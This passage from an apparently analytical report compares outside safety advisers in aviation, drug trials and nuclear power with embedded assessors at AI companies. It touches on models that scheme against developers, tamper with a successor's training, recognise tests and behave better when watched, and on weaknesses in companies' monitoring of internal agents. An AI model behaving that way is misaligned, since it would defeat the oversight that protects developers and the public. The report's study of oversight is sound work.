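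These changes did not remove the pressure at once. In 2021, after the new law passed, the FAA questioned a small sample of 32 Boeing unit members, and about a third described problems such as pressure or obstacles to being open with the agency.

The Act also required a review by outside experts, who began work in March 2023. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, studied seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews at six company sites. Their report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, appeared in February 2024 with 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that some remained, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking" (the order in which the company sends staff home without pay when work is short).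 It concluded that these remaining opportunities affected how well unit members could do their delegated work.

Boeing had therefore changed the reporting line but left managers some ways to retaliate through pay. Unit members were also among the interviewees who doubted that the company's system for reporting safety problems would protect them, and that doubt could keep staff from using it.

The FAA accepted the whole report in September 2024. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) lists 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The agency said it was tracking each one. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years, though it can grant up to five. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again. It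 had taken that power away in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787.

The same month, the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The agency alleged that in one of them, a Boeing employee pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the unit member had decided the aircraft did not meet the standards. The alleged pressure came more than two years after the reforms took effect, while the expert panel was at work. Because the law forbade the pressure itself, the FAA could act without proving that Boeing had punished anyone. But the proposed fine was tiny for a company with annual revenue of more than $60 billion.

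### The Nimrod safety case

An adviser who works for a separate company and reports to no one at the firm under review can still fail. On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that fuel had reached a very hot surface in a part of the aircraft that had no fire protection and that the crew could not enter.

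The aircraft had a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a machine is safe enough for its intended use. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, carried out the first two phases of the work between 2001 and 2005. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. The ministry also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, a company formed in 2001 from the ministry's research agency. QinetiQ did not help draft the safety case and did not work for BAE Systems. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry into the loss, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

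QinetiQ supported BAE Systems' work through a series of omissions. It never clarified what its own role required. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, among them the fire hazard that later destroyed XV230. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems still gave the impression that it had finished. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the most important one and asked no searching questions. It then supported the work without having read BAE Systems' reports. The project team also signed off the work, and handled the remaining hazards badly in the third phase.

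In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave wrote that this should have been a "wake up call". The safety case was the best opportunity to find design flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. The inquiry named and criticised ten people from the ministry, BAE Systems and QinetiQ.

QinetiQ was formally independent of BAE Systems, but its client was the project team, which wanted the document finished and had its own work to defend. The ministry as a whole was also QinetiQ's largest customer. An adviser in that position has a commercial reason to be agreeable. Haddon-Cave, however, mainly blamed a lax approach and a widespread belief that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe anyway. On that account, QinetiQ never did the reading that might have led it to object, so it had no objection to suppress for the sake of a contract.

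Having someone else pay QinetiQ would not have been enough to prevent this failure. The ministry would also have needed to specify which documents QinetiQ had to read and check that it had read them. QinetiQ's support may have done harm, because an independent adviser's approval gives everyone else a reason to stop looking for problems. Haddon-Cave said in a statement that December that the ministry had accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent authority for the airworthiness of military aircraft.

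### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's request. Balesni had worked on OpenAI's side of that investigation. Wang had helped lead the company's safety case programme. Like Boeing's unit members, they checked the safety of products their salaries depended on, but no law gave their role special status.

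OpenAI said that day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company later described a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in. On 9 October it announced that an investigation had found breaches of clear policies. It said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

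Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that gave more detail. In September, an article described the design of Astra, a new OpenAI model whose reasoning is harder for people to follow. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source. It suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. The security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and found that some of the chats used disappearing messages. OpenAI also had reason to worry about secrecy because, only weeks earlier, the authorities had arrested a person accused of bugging its confidential meetings.

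The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They deny being the source of the Astra article, which they say damaged their work on an agreement between companies to limit models whose reasoning nobody can monitor. They write that they did not believe they had ever gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders.

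Each of them also answered a separate allegation. Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. According to the letter, the rules for the investigation were not yet settled, and Korbak followed them as they stood. Balesni had discussed the cross-company work with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. OpenAI told Wang that the reason was access to an executive's email. Wang had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. Wang accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes.

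The letter's three requests were that OpenAI keep its promise to host outside assessors, preserve the ability to monitor its most advanced models, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI responded publicly in its 9 October statement, and Forlini also mentions an internal memo. None of the three oversight bodies is publicly known to have replied. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but that work continued, and METR took part in the November pilot.

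### What outsiders cannot establish

Both sides agree that the researchers talked to people outside the company, but they disagree on whether anything confidential was shared. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that Balesni shared edited documents, so part of the dispute may be over what counts as sensitive. A description of a model's design with the numbers removed might look harmless to a safety researcher but valuable to a competitor. Outsiders cannot compare the documents with OpenAI's policies because neither is public. If messages have been permanently lost, even the company may not know everything they contained.

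OpenAI and the researchers also disagree about how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers say staff were working out the rules as they went along. Both could be right if staff knew about a general ban on sharing secrets but were unsure how it applied to a new kind of outside investigation. Unclear rules give an employer considerable power over staff whose job includes talking to outsiders, because it can overlook one employee's breach and dismiss another for the same thing.

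Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, which the company denies. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and the company is not known to have fired them for it, so taking a stand on safety does not seem to have been enough to lose a job. But all three researchers worked on safety, and two had helped investigate the company's most embarrassing failure. To judge who is right, an outsider would have to know how OpenAI treated employees in other departments who handled information in the same way.

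OpenAI had a similar dispute earlier, in April 2024, when it dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October with 11 sets of questions, and asked for answers by 13 November. They wanted to know what the three people OpenAI had fired had shared and with whom, why OpenAI considered this grounds for dismissal, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

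Even a justified dismissal can make other employees more cautious. The letter says that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI could reduce that fear without revealing secrets by publishing its rules on contact with outside assessors, as the researchers requested.

### Whistleblower protection for AI safety staff

Most private employees in the United States, including in California, work "at will", meaning an employer may fire them for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid firing employees for making certain reports. The protection depends mainly on what the employee reported and to whom.

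| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier AI developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate |
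| Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code | Employees generally | A suspected breach of the law | Public authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act | Internal channels and public authorities; the public in limited circumstances |
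| The US Sarbanes–Oxley Act | Employees of companies listed on a stock exchange | Suspected fraud against shareholders | Federal agencies, Congress, or a superior |

SB 53 is the closest fit for safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give anyone who files one monthly updates on the response. An employee who sues over a dismissal has to show that a protected report contributed to it. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

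The dismissed researchers would probably count as protected employees, because their work involved assessing dangerous incidents. But the law would not protect a message they sent to METR or Redwood Research, even one about a grave danger, because neither organization is on the list of recipients. This is true even though OpenAI had asked METR to investigate. The general rule in section 1102.5 has the same gap, and it also exempts an employer's action against staff who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets.

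Balesni's discussions with board members and executives come closer to what SB 53 protects. A court would have to find that the discussions revealed a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the Act, and that they contributed to the dismissal. A general argument that the industry should keep its models easy to monitor might be too broad to qualify. If a court accepted the discussions as protected reports, OpenAI would have to produce strong evidence of the policy violations that it has so far described only in outline. Wang's account of the email involves no safety report. The letter to the oversight bodies cannot have caused the dismissals because it came a week after them.

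European law might protect more contacts with outsiders, but mainly for people with a working relationship in Europe. The directive allows disclosure to the public if the authorities fail to act on a report or if the danger is imminent, and it requires an employer to justify any harm done to someone who made a protected report. It still would not clearly cover private messages to a trusted expert. Sarbanes–Oxley has applied to Anthropic's staff since the company listed its shares in November, but it covers a safety concern only if the concern also involves misleading investors. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover dangers to public safety even if no law had been broken, but again only for reports to the government or within the company.

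Aviation law goes further than any of these, because it forbids a supervisor to interfere with a unit member's judgement in the first place. Under California's SB 53, a manager at an AI developer can press a safety researcher to approve a model, and the researcher has no claim until the company retaliates for a protected report. SB 53 also protects only employees, so an outside assessor who loses the next contract after a critical report could not sue under it.

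## What advisers are allowed to see

QinetiQ could have read the Nimrod reports but did not. Other advisers want documents that the organisation won't hand over, or don't know the documents exist. Managers can steer advice by withholding information, without lying. If they pass on nine reassuring test results and leave out a tenth that they consider unreliable, an honest adviser may reach the wrong conclusion even though every figure provided is accurate.

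Clinical research and nuclear power dealt with this problem decades before AI companies did. In a drug trial, the advisers see results that the company paying for the trial cannot. At a US nuclear plant, government inspectors can go almost anywhere the plant's employees can.

### Data monitoring committees

In a large drug trial, a computer usually assigns patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison treatment. The patients, their doctors and the sponsor (typically the company that makes the drug) don't know who is receiving which. This blinding keeps people's hopes from biasing the results, but if the drug is killing patients, their doctors may have no way to tell.

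A data monitoring committee watches for that. It is a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who see the results for each treatment group while the trial is still running, and who advise the sponsor whether to go on. A typical meeting has four steps:

1. Before the meeting, a statistician with no other part in running the trial combines the data with the key showing who received which treatment. The statistician writes one report on all patients together and another that compares the groups.
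2. In an open session, the sponsor's staff and the lead doctors discuss the first report with the committee. It covers matters such as recruitment, missing data and how many patients have dropped out.
3. The sponsor's staff and the doctors then leave. In this closed session the committee reads the second report, compares deaths and side effects between the groups, and checks the differences against thresholds in a charter written before the trial began.
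4. The committee recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. If the advice is to continue, the sponsor normally learns nothing about the figures behind it. The sponsor makes the final decision.

The thresholds have to be strict because the committee looks at the data several times. A single test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when the treatments are equally good. With five evenly spaced tests at that level, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a common remedy in 1979. With *K* planned looks, the difference between the groups at look *k*, measured in standard errors, has to exceed

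threshold = *c* × √(*K* / *k*)

For five looks, *c* is about 2.04. The threshold is therefore 4.56 at the first look, when there is little data, and falls to 2.04 at the last. Committees often accept weaker evidence that a drug does harm.

### How a committee stopped Pfizer's torcetrapib trial

In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a drug that raises HDL ("good") cholesterol, in about 15,000 patients at high risk of heart disease. Half took it with a statin, and half took the statin alone. Pfizer had spent roughly $800 million on the drug. On 30 November its chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, told investors that torcetrapib was among the most important compounds of the generation.

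Two days later the monitoring committee recommended stopping the trial, because 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group. If the drug had made no difference, each of the 133 deaths would have been equally likely in either group, and the gap would have had a standard deviation of √133, or about 11.5. The gap of 31 was 2.7 times that. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one trial in a hundred, which was the threshold for deaths. Pfizer stopped the trial the same day and abandoned the drug.

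The committee's influence is unusually easy to see here because Kindler's speech records what Pfizer intended to do without the advice. The sponsor normally appoints and pays the members of such a committee, so it lacks the protections that the Boeing and Google cases suggest an adviser needs. Its access to information partly makes up for this. Pfizer had not seen the evidence, so it could not argue that the committee had misread it, and continuing to give patients the drug after such a warning would have been very hard to defend to regulators or in court.

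No public register records these committees' recommendations, so there is no reliable figure for how often sponsors follow them. Such a figure would also overstate the committees' influence, because many meetings end with advice to continue as planned, which sponsors can follow without changing anything.

A committee that sees the data can also check what the sponsor tells the public. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective in a US trial. The monitoring committee had seen later figures and warned US health officials that the company might have used outdated data. The officials made the concern public within a day, and AstraZeneca revised the figure to 76% the same week.

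Keeping the sponsor blind also stops it from releasing early results, which can mislead people and compromise the trial. In 2015 the drug company Orexigen disclosed favourable early results from a heart-safety trial of its weight-loss drug while the trial was still running. With a quarter of the planned data in, patients on the drug had suffered 41% fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. By the halfway point the difference had shrunk to 12%, which could easily have been chance. The doctors leading the trial recommended ending it because the disclosure had compromised it, and Orexigen agreed.

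An AI developer can't be blind in this way, because its own engineers train the model and read the test results every day. An outside assessor always starts with less information than the company. The nuclear arrangement is closer to what AI companies have promised.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The commission has long kept at least two inspectors at each operating site. They visit the control room, read the overnight logs, attend the plant's planning meetings and watch safety equipment being tested. They choose much of what they inspect from day to day, so the plant cannot prepare only the parts it expects them to visit.

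Charnock and colleagues cite the US federal rule on inspectors' access to nuclear plants as one precedent for embedded assessment in AI. The rule requires plant owners to give Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once the inspectors have identified themselves and met the requirements for security and radiation protection. Owners must also provide office space. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Other federal rules let inspectors talk to workers in private and forbid employers to punish workers for what they tell the commission.

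Inspectors who spend years at one plant may start to see problems as its managers do, so the commission normally moves them after at most seven years. It also restricts their ownership of shares in the industry. Plants fund the inspections through fees, but the commission collects the money, picks the inspectors and decides on their careers. The drawback of rotation is that each new inspector needs time to learn how the plant works.

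Good access did not prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin inner layer of steel still held back the high-pressure coolant. Acid deposits had been building up for years. Inspectors stationed at the plant had the right to see this evidence, but nobody drew the right conclusion from it in time. In its own review, the commission found that it had failed to put together information it already had or could have obtained.

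### Why AI assessors want to work inside companies

Until recently, an outside evaluator of an AI model usually got remote access to a nearly finished version shortly before the public release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (secretly working against their developers), gives three reasons why this is not enough in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

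The first reason is that companies use new models internally long before releasing them, and a model could do serious damage in that period, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Testing at release comes too late to prevent such damage. It also could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

Much of the danger depends on how the company oversees the model. Testing the model alone can't establish whether the company's monitoring covers everywhere the model runs, or what staff do when an alert goes off. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

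Having assessors work on site can also suit the developer, which can keep secrets on its own machines instead of sending them to an outsider. Charnock and colleagues add that an assessor who already knows the systems can investigate an accident much faster. OpenAI had no such assessor when it asked METR and Redwood Research to look into the Hugging Face break-in. Staff from the two organizations worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August 2026. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

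### From pledges to agreements

In the September pledges, Amodei presented embedded evaluators as a way to verify that AI companies follow their stated safety practices, and Altman promised "employee-like access". That phrase does not specify which employee's access the assessor would have, and an intern and a head of research see very different things. Charnock and colleagues propose defining it as the access given to staff who carry out similar risk assessments, or to senior researchers working on alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend.

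Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, provides for six staff, up from one in the March pilot. Outside evaluators have tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor internal AI agents, and found weaknesses at both companies.

Evidence shown to advisers may not reach the public. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which used internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to NPR, the report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers could not check much of the basis for METR's conclusion.

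The agreements OpenAI signed with its four assessors for the November pilot are a clear improvement on the terms it had offered a year before. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from those earlier contracts. Assessors needed written approval to publish, and anything they produced by using an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information. In one excerpt the terms of the agreement were also confidential, so an assessor under that contract could not freely tell readers what restrictions it had worked under.

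The new agreements let assessors describe those restrictions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of such agreements. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, promises to report what further access its staff asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how each refusal affected the conclusions.

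### The terms of OpenAI's pilot

Apollo Research and Transluce have described their terms in the most detail. The table sets them beside those of a nuclear plant's resident inspectors.

| Term | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Resident inspectors at a US nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Members of its team, whom OpenAI must approve | Usually two or more, whom the regulator chooses |
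| Duration | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Permanent presence; normally no more than seven years for each inspector |
| Systems | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally; selected tests and records | The plant, its records and its activities, on the same footing as regular employees |
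| Contact with employees | Pre-approved staff; others once OpenAI knows of the contact | No right to interview staff among its published terms | Any worker, in private |
| Redaction right | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | None; the regulator decides what to withhold |
| Publication | Two public reports | One public report, without results on internal-only models | Regular public inspection reports |
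| Conflicts of interest | Earlier joint research with OpenAI | No payment; OpenAI covers computing costs and can screen staff for conflicts | Limits on owning shares in the industry |

Apollo's task is to judge four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's announcement: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that thorough testing does not provoke models to do so, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning if a model reasoned its way towards subversion. Apollo's first report will cover the claim about training, and its second will cover the other three. Both reports will also list the questions the team could not assess.

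METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it and can examine versions of the model from different stages of training. Choosing the largest run leaves less room for suspicion than a discretionary choice by the company would, because a run's size is unrelated to how well it went. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, which would cover the company's monitoring.

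Goodfire, by contrast, will work mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. It specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does, and its staff will help to monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also notes a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If the report is right, Goodfire has shown some independence, but the possibility of another offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less of an outside judgement on OpenAI's decisions than the other three assessments do.

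OpenAI also has protocols on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. Anthropic's trust evidently had no cooling-off period when Cuéllar left it to join Anthropic.

### What employees may tell assessors

An engineer may know things that a company's documents leave out, such as that a monitoring tool failed for a weekend or that a test passed only on the fourth attempt. Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that conversations with employees help assessors find their blind spots, and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff.

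Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. In what it publishes, Apollo cannot use information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

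The second rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken or have a grievance, and a report that repeated unchecked claims would deserve little trust. Suppose an engineer says that staff switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this without anyone's permission if it finds the gap in the logs. Without access to those logs, it has to ask the company, which then learns that somebody has been talking about the monitor and, in a small team, would soon work out who.

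The requirement to tell OpenAI about unplanned conversations is harder to defend. If an employee wanted to raise a concern quietly, the company would still hear about the contact first. After Korbak's dismissal, whatever the reason for it, a cautious colleague might say nothing. The nuclear rules on private conversations exist for such employees.

OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally. Both provisions help an assessor who already knows whom to ask and what to ask about.

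According to Von Arx, none of the assessors can read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use at work. The company has good reasons to hesitate, since the messages contain personal matters, legal advice and trade secrets unrelated to safety. But staff often argue about a risk in messages before anyone writes a document about it. OpenAI could let assessors read only the channels where teams discuss monitoring or security alerts, which would protect most of the private material.

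### What assessors may publish

Apollo can publish an unfavourable conclusion, but OpenAI has the right to redact confidential evidence that supports it. OpenAI may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. This rule prevents the most blatant abuse but would be hard to enforce in a close case, because the most embarrassing facts about a company's security or training methods are often confidential too. Apollo can tell readers how much the redactions matter, so they would at least be able to see if a company had removed too much.

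Transluce works under a stricter limit. It is allowed to examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. The Hugging Face incident began during internal use, and such use is one of Apollo's main reasons for wanting assessors inside companies. Transluce's public report will therefore leave out the models that outsiders have the fewest other ways to learn about.

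The Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's findings without redactions. This is probably the most valuable term in the agreement, because the committee can halt a release and no longer has to rely on managers' summaries of what the assessors found. As in the closed session of a data monitoring committee, the fullest information goes to a small group outside management. But OpenAI's managers have also seen the underlying results, and they decided which results Transluce could examine.

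Security researchers commonly give software companies time to fix a flaw before publishing it, because attackers could exploit it once it is public. OpenAI asks its assessors to do the same. There is less reason to delay publication when the finding concerns a past decision or a weak procedure that no outsider could exploit.

### The dispute over Apollo's access

Critics of the pilot mainly compare it with Altman's promise. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. After the announcement, Korbak said that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access, and called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. NPR reported that Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, replied to such criticism that assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive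 tools and models.

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI deserves credit for voluntarily admitting capable assessors, but that the pilot still falls short of Altman's September pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling an agreement called the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company may be retreating from the pledge, though he hopes the pilot will lead to something broader. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, which gives some grounds for that hope.

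In early December the dispute shifted from the promise to the agreement itself. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the *initial* access the company had intended to give. Chen also said OpenAI was disappointed at an attempt to influence its decision while the two sides were still talking.

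The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's announcement promised access to "selected" models and divided the work into stages, so limited access at the start would not necessarily break its terms. But it also listed several kinds of evidence for the first stage alone, including public and unreleased models. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access offered was less than that, and too little to assess the claims Apollo is supposed to judge. Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

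Nightingale's objection is easy to check against the four claims. One part of one model's training might contain enough evidence to judge whether that part rewarded subversion, but it contains no evidence about whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, which happens outside that part of training.

Nor can more thorough work within a narrow scope make up for the missing breadth. Suppose an assessor reads *n* randomly chosen records of a model's behaviour and finds no subversion. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% gives an upper limit on the rate:

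*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

An assessor who reads 3,000 records and finds no subversion can be fairly confident that it occurs in fewer than one record in 1,000. But this limit applies only to the collection the records came from, so records from one stage of training put no limit on the rate in other stages or in daily use, however many the assessor reads. If the company picked the records, the calculation does not hold even for that stage.

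Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design that helps to expose this kind of shortfall. The developer states a specific safety claim, and the evaluator tries to verify or disprove it and reports the result publicly. An assessor asked only to "review safety" could see very little and still produce a respectable report. When the claim is specific, outsiders can ask whether the evidence is sufficient to settle it. But a developer may prefer to state claims it expects to be verified, so the assessor also needs some say in which claims to test. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

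Because Apollo had the right to speak about its limits, outsiders learned of the dispute less than three weeks after the pilot began, instead of months later in a final report. Apollo took a risk in speaking, since it depends on OpenAI for the rest of the access and for any later assessment. Chen's reply suggests that OpenAI did not welcome the disclosure.

### Continuous access and quarterly reports

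Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, pose seven design questions in their paper. Their answers go well beyond what OpenAI has agreed to.

They want assessors to have access to systems, people and documents together, because each makes up for gaps in the others. An assessor can test a monitoring tool directly, ask the engineers why it ignores certain activity, and read the reports of earlier failures. They also recommend that assessors be present continuously rather than for a fixed or flexible period. AI companies change their models and safeguards so often that a finding may be out of date within months, and an assessor who has left can't test whether a repair worked.

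An assessor who stays longer is more likely to be present when a safeguard fails. If a safeguard fails for one week at a random point in the year, an assessor who is there for six weeks has about a 13% chance of being present for at least part of the failure. For a four-month stay, the chance is about 35%. Good logs would let the assessor find some earlier failures, but only if the company kept the logs and gave the assessor access to them.

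The paper allows periodic reviews only as a stopgap where a continuous presence is not yet feasible. These reviews can run longer if necessary, with further investigations after serious incidents or major changes. The paper also discusses unannounced visits at the assessor's discretion. Nuclear inspectors have used such visits for decades, but OpenAI's pilot has no publicly known provision for them.

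Before the work starts, both sides should agree on the terms, including access, security, the assessor's independence and legal protection. An assessor who has to negotiate these after finding something serious is in a weak position. Apollo and OpenAI signed an agreement and still disagreed about what it covered, which suggests that agreements also need to define their scope precisely.

Disclosure can range from complete silence to a detailed report. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least once a quarter, covering the scope of the work, the findings and evidence, the main uncertainties, and any recommendations the developer has not yet acted on. They would give the developer a narrow right to redact, and the assessor would state whether any redaction matters to the conclusions. Apollo's redaction terms are fairly close to this proposal. Its arrangement is much further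 from the recommended quarterly reporting, because a pilot of a few months produces one or two reports and then ends.

The paper discusses how on-site assessments can burden or harm developers. Assessors will sometimes come across secrets unrelated to their work, and they take up the time of busy staff. Their findings may also damage the company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits. The paper suggests vetting assessors, keeping them away from unrelated projects, limiting what they can take off site, and having staff supervise them. Supervision needs the most care, because a company employee who sits in on every interview to protect trade secrets may also hear a colleague describe a problem that managers would prefer to keep quiet.

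OpenAI's pilot comes closest to the recommendations on escalation. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact at the company and can then take the matter to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. This lets outsiders bypass the managers whose work they are assessing, but Transluce's published terms don't require the committee to answer.

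## Whether anyone must answer the advice

The easiest way to reject advice is to say nothing. Managers who ignore a report don't have to give a reason, and if the danger proves real, they can say they were still considering the report. A duty to reply removes that option by setting a deadline for managers to accept the advice or explain why they reject it.

The recipient still makes the decision, but a named official has to write down a reason, which engineers can check and investigators may quote after an accident. An official without a good reason may find it easier to accept the advice. The rule doesn't require the reason to be good, however, so its effect depends largely on who reads the reply and what they can do about it. The three rules in the table differ most on those points.

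| | UK nuclear site licence, condition 13 | US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | US National Transportation Safety Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must reply | The operator of the site | The energy secretary | The transportation secretary |
| Trigger | The operator intends to reject its committee's advice, in whole or in part | The board publishes a formal recommendation | The board sends the secretary a formal recommendation |
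| Deadline | As soon as practicable | 45 days, with a possible extension | 90 days |
| Who sees the reply | The nuclear regulator | The public | The public |
| After a refusal | The regulator can use its own powers | The board repeats or revises its advice; the secretary makes a final decision and reports it to Congress | The board can record the refusal as unacceptable and repeat the recommendation |

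### British nuclear operators

In Britain, Condition 13 of every nuclear site licence requires the operator to set up a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including at least one who is independent of its operations. The operator must refer certain safety matters to the committee and send the Office for Nuclear Regulation a full record of each meeting, including any advice, within 14 days. If the operator intends to reject any of that advice, it must tell the regulator and explain why.

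The regulator therefore learns from the minutes what the committee advised, even if the operator never mentions a disagreement. If the operator quietly ignored the advice, the minutes would not match what was happening at the plant. The duty to explain starts when the operator *intends* to reject advice, so the explanation should arrive while the regulator still has time to intervene.

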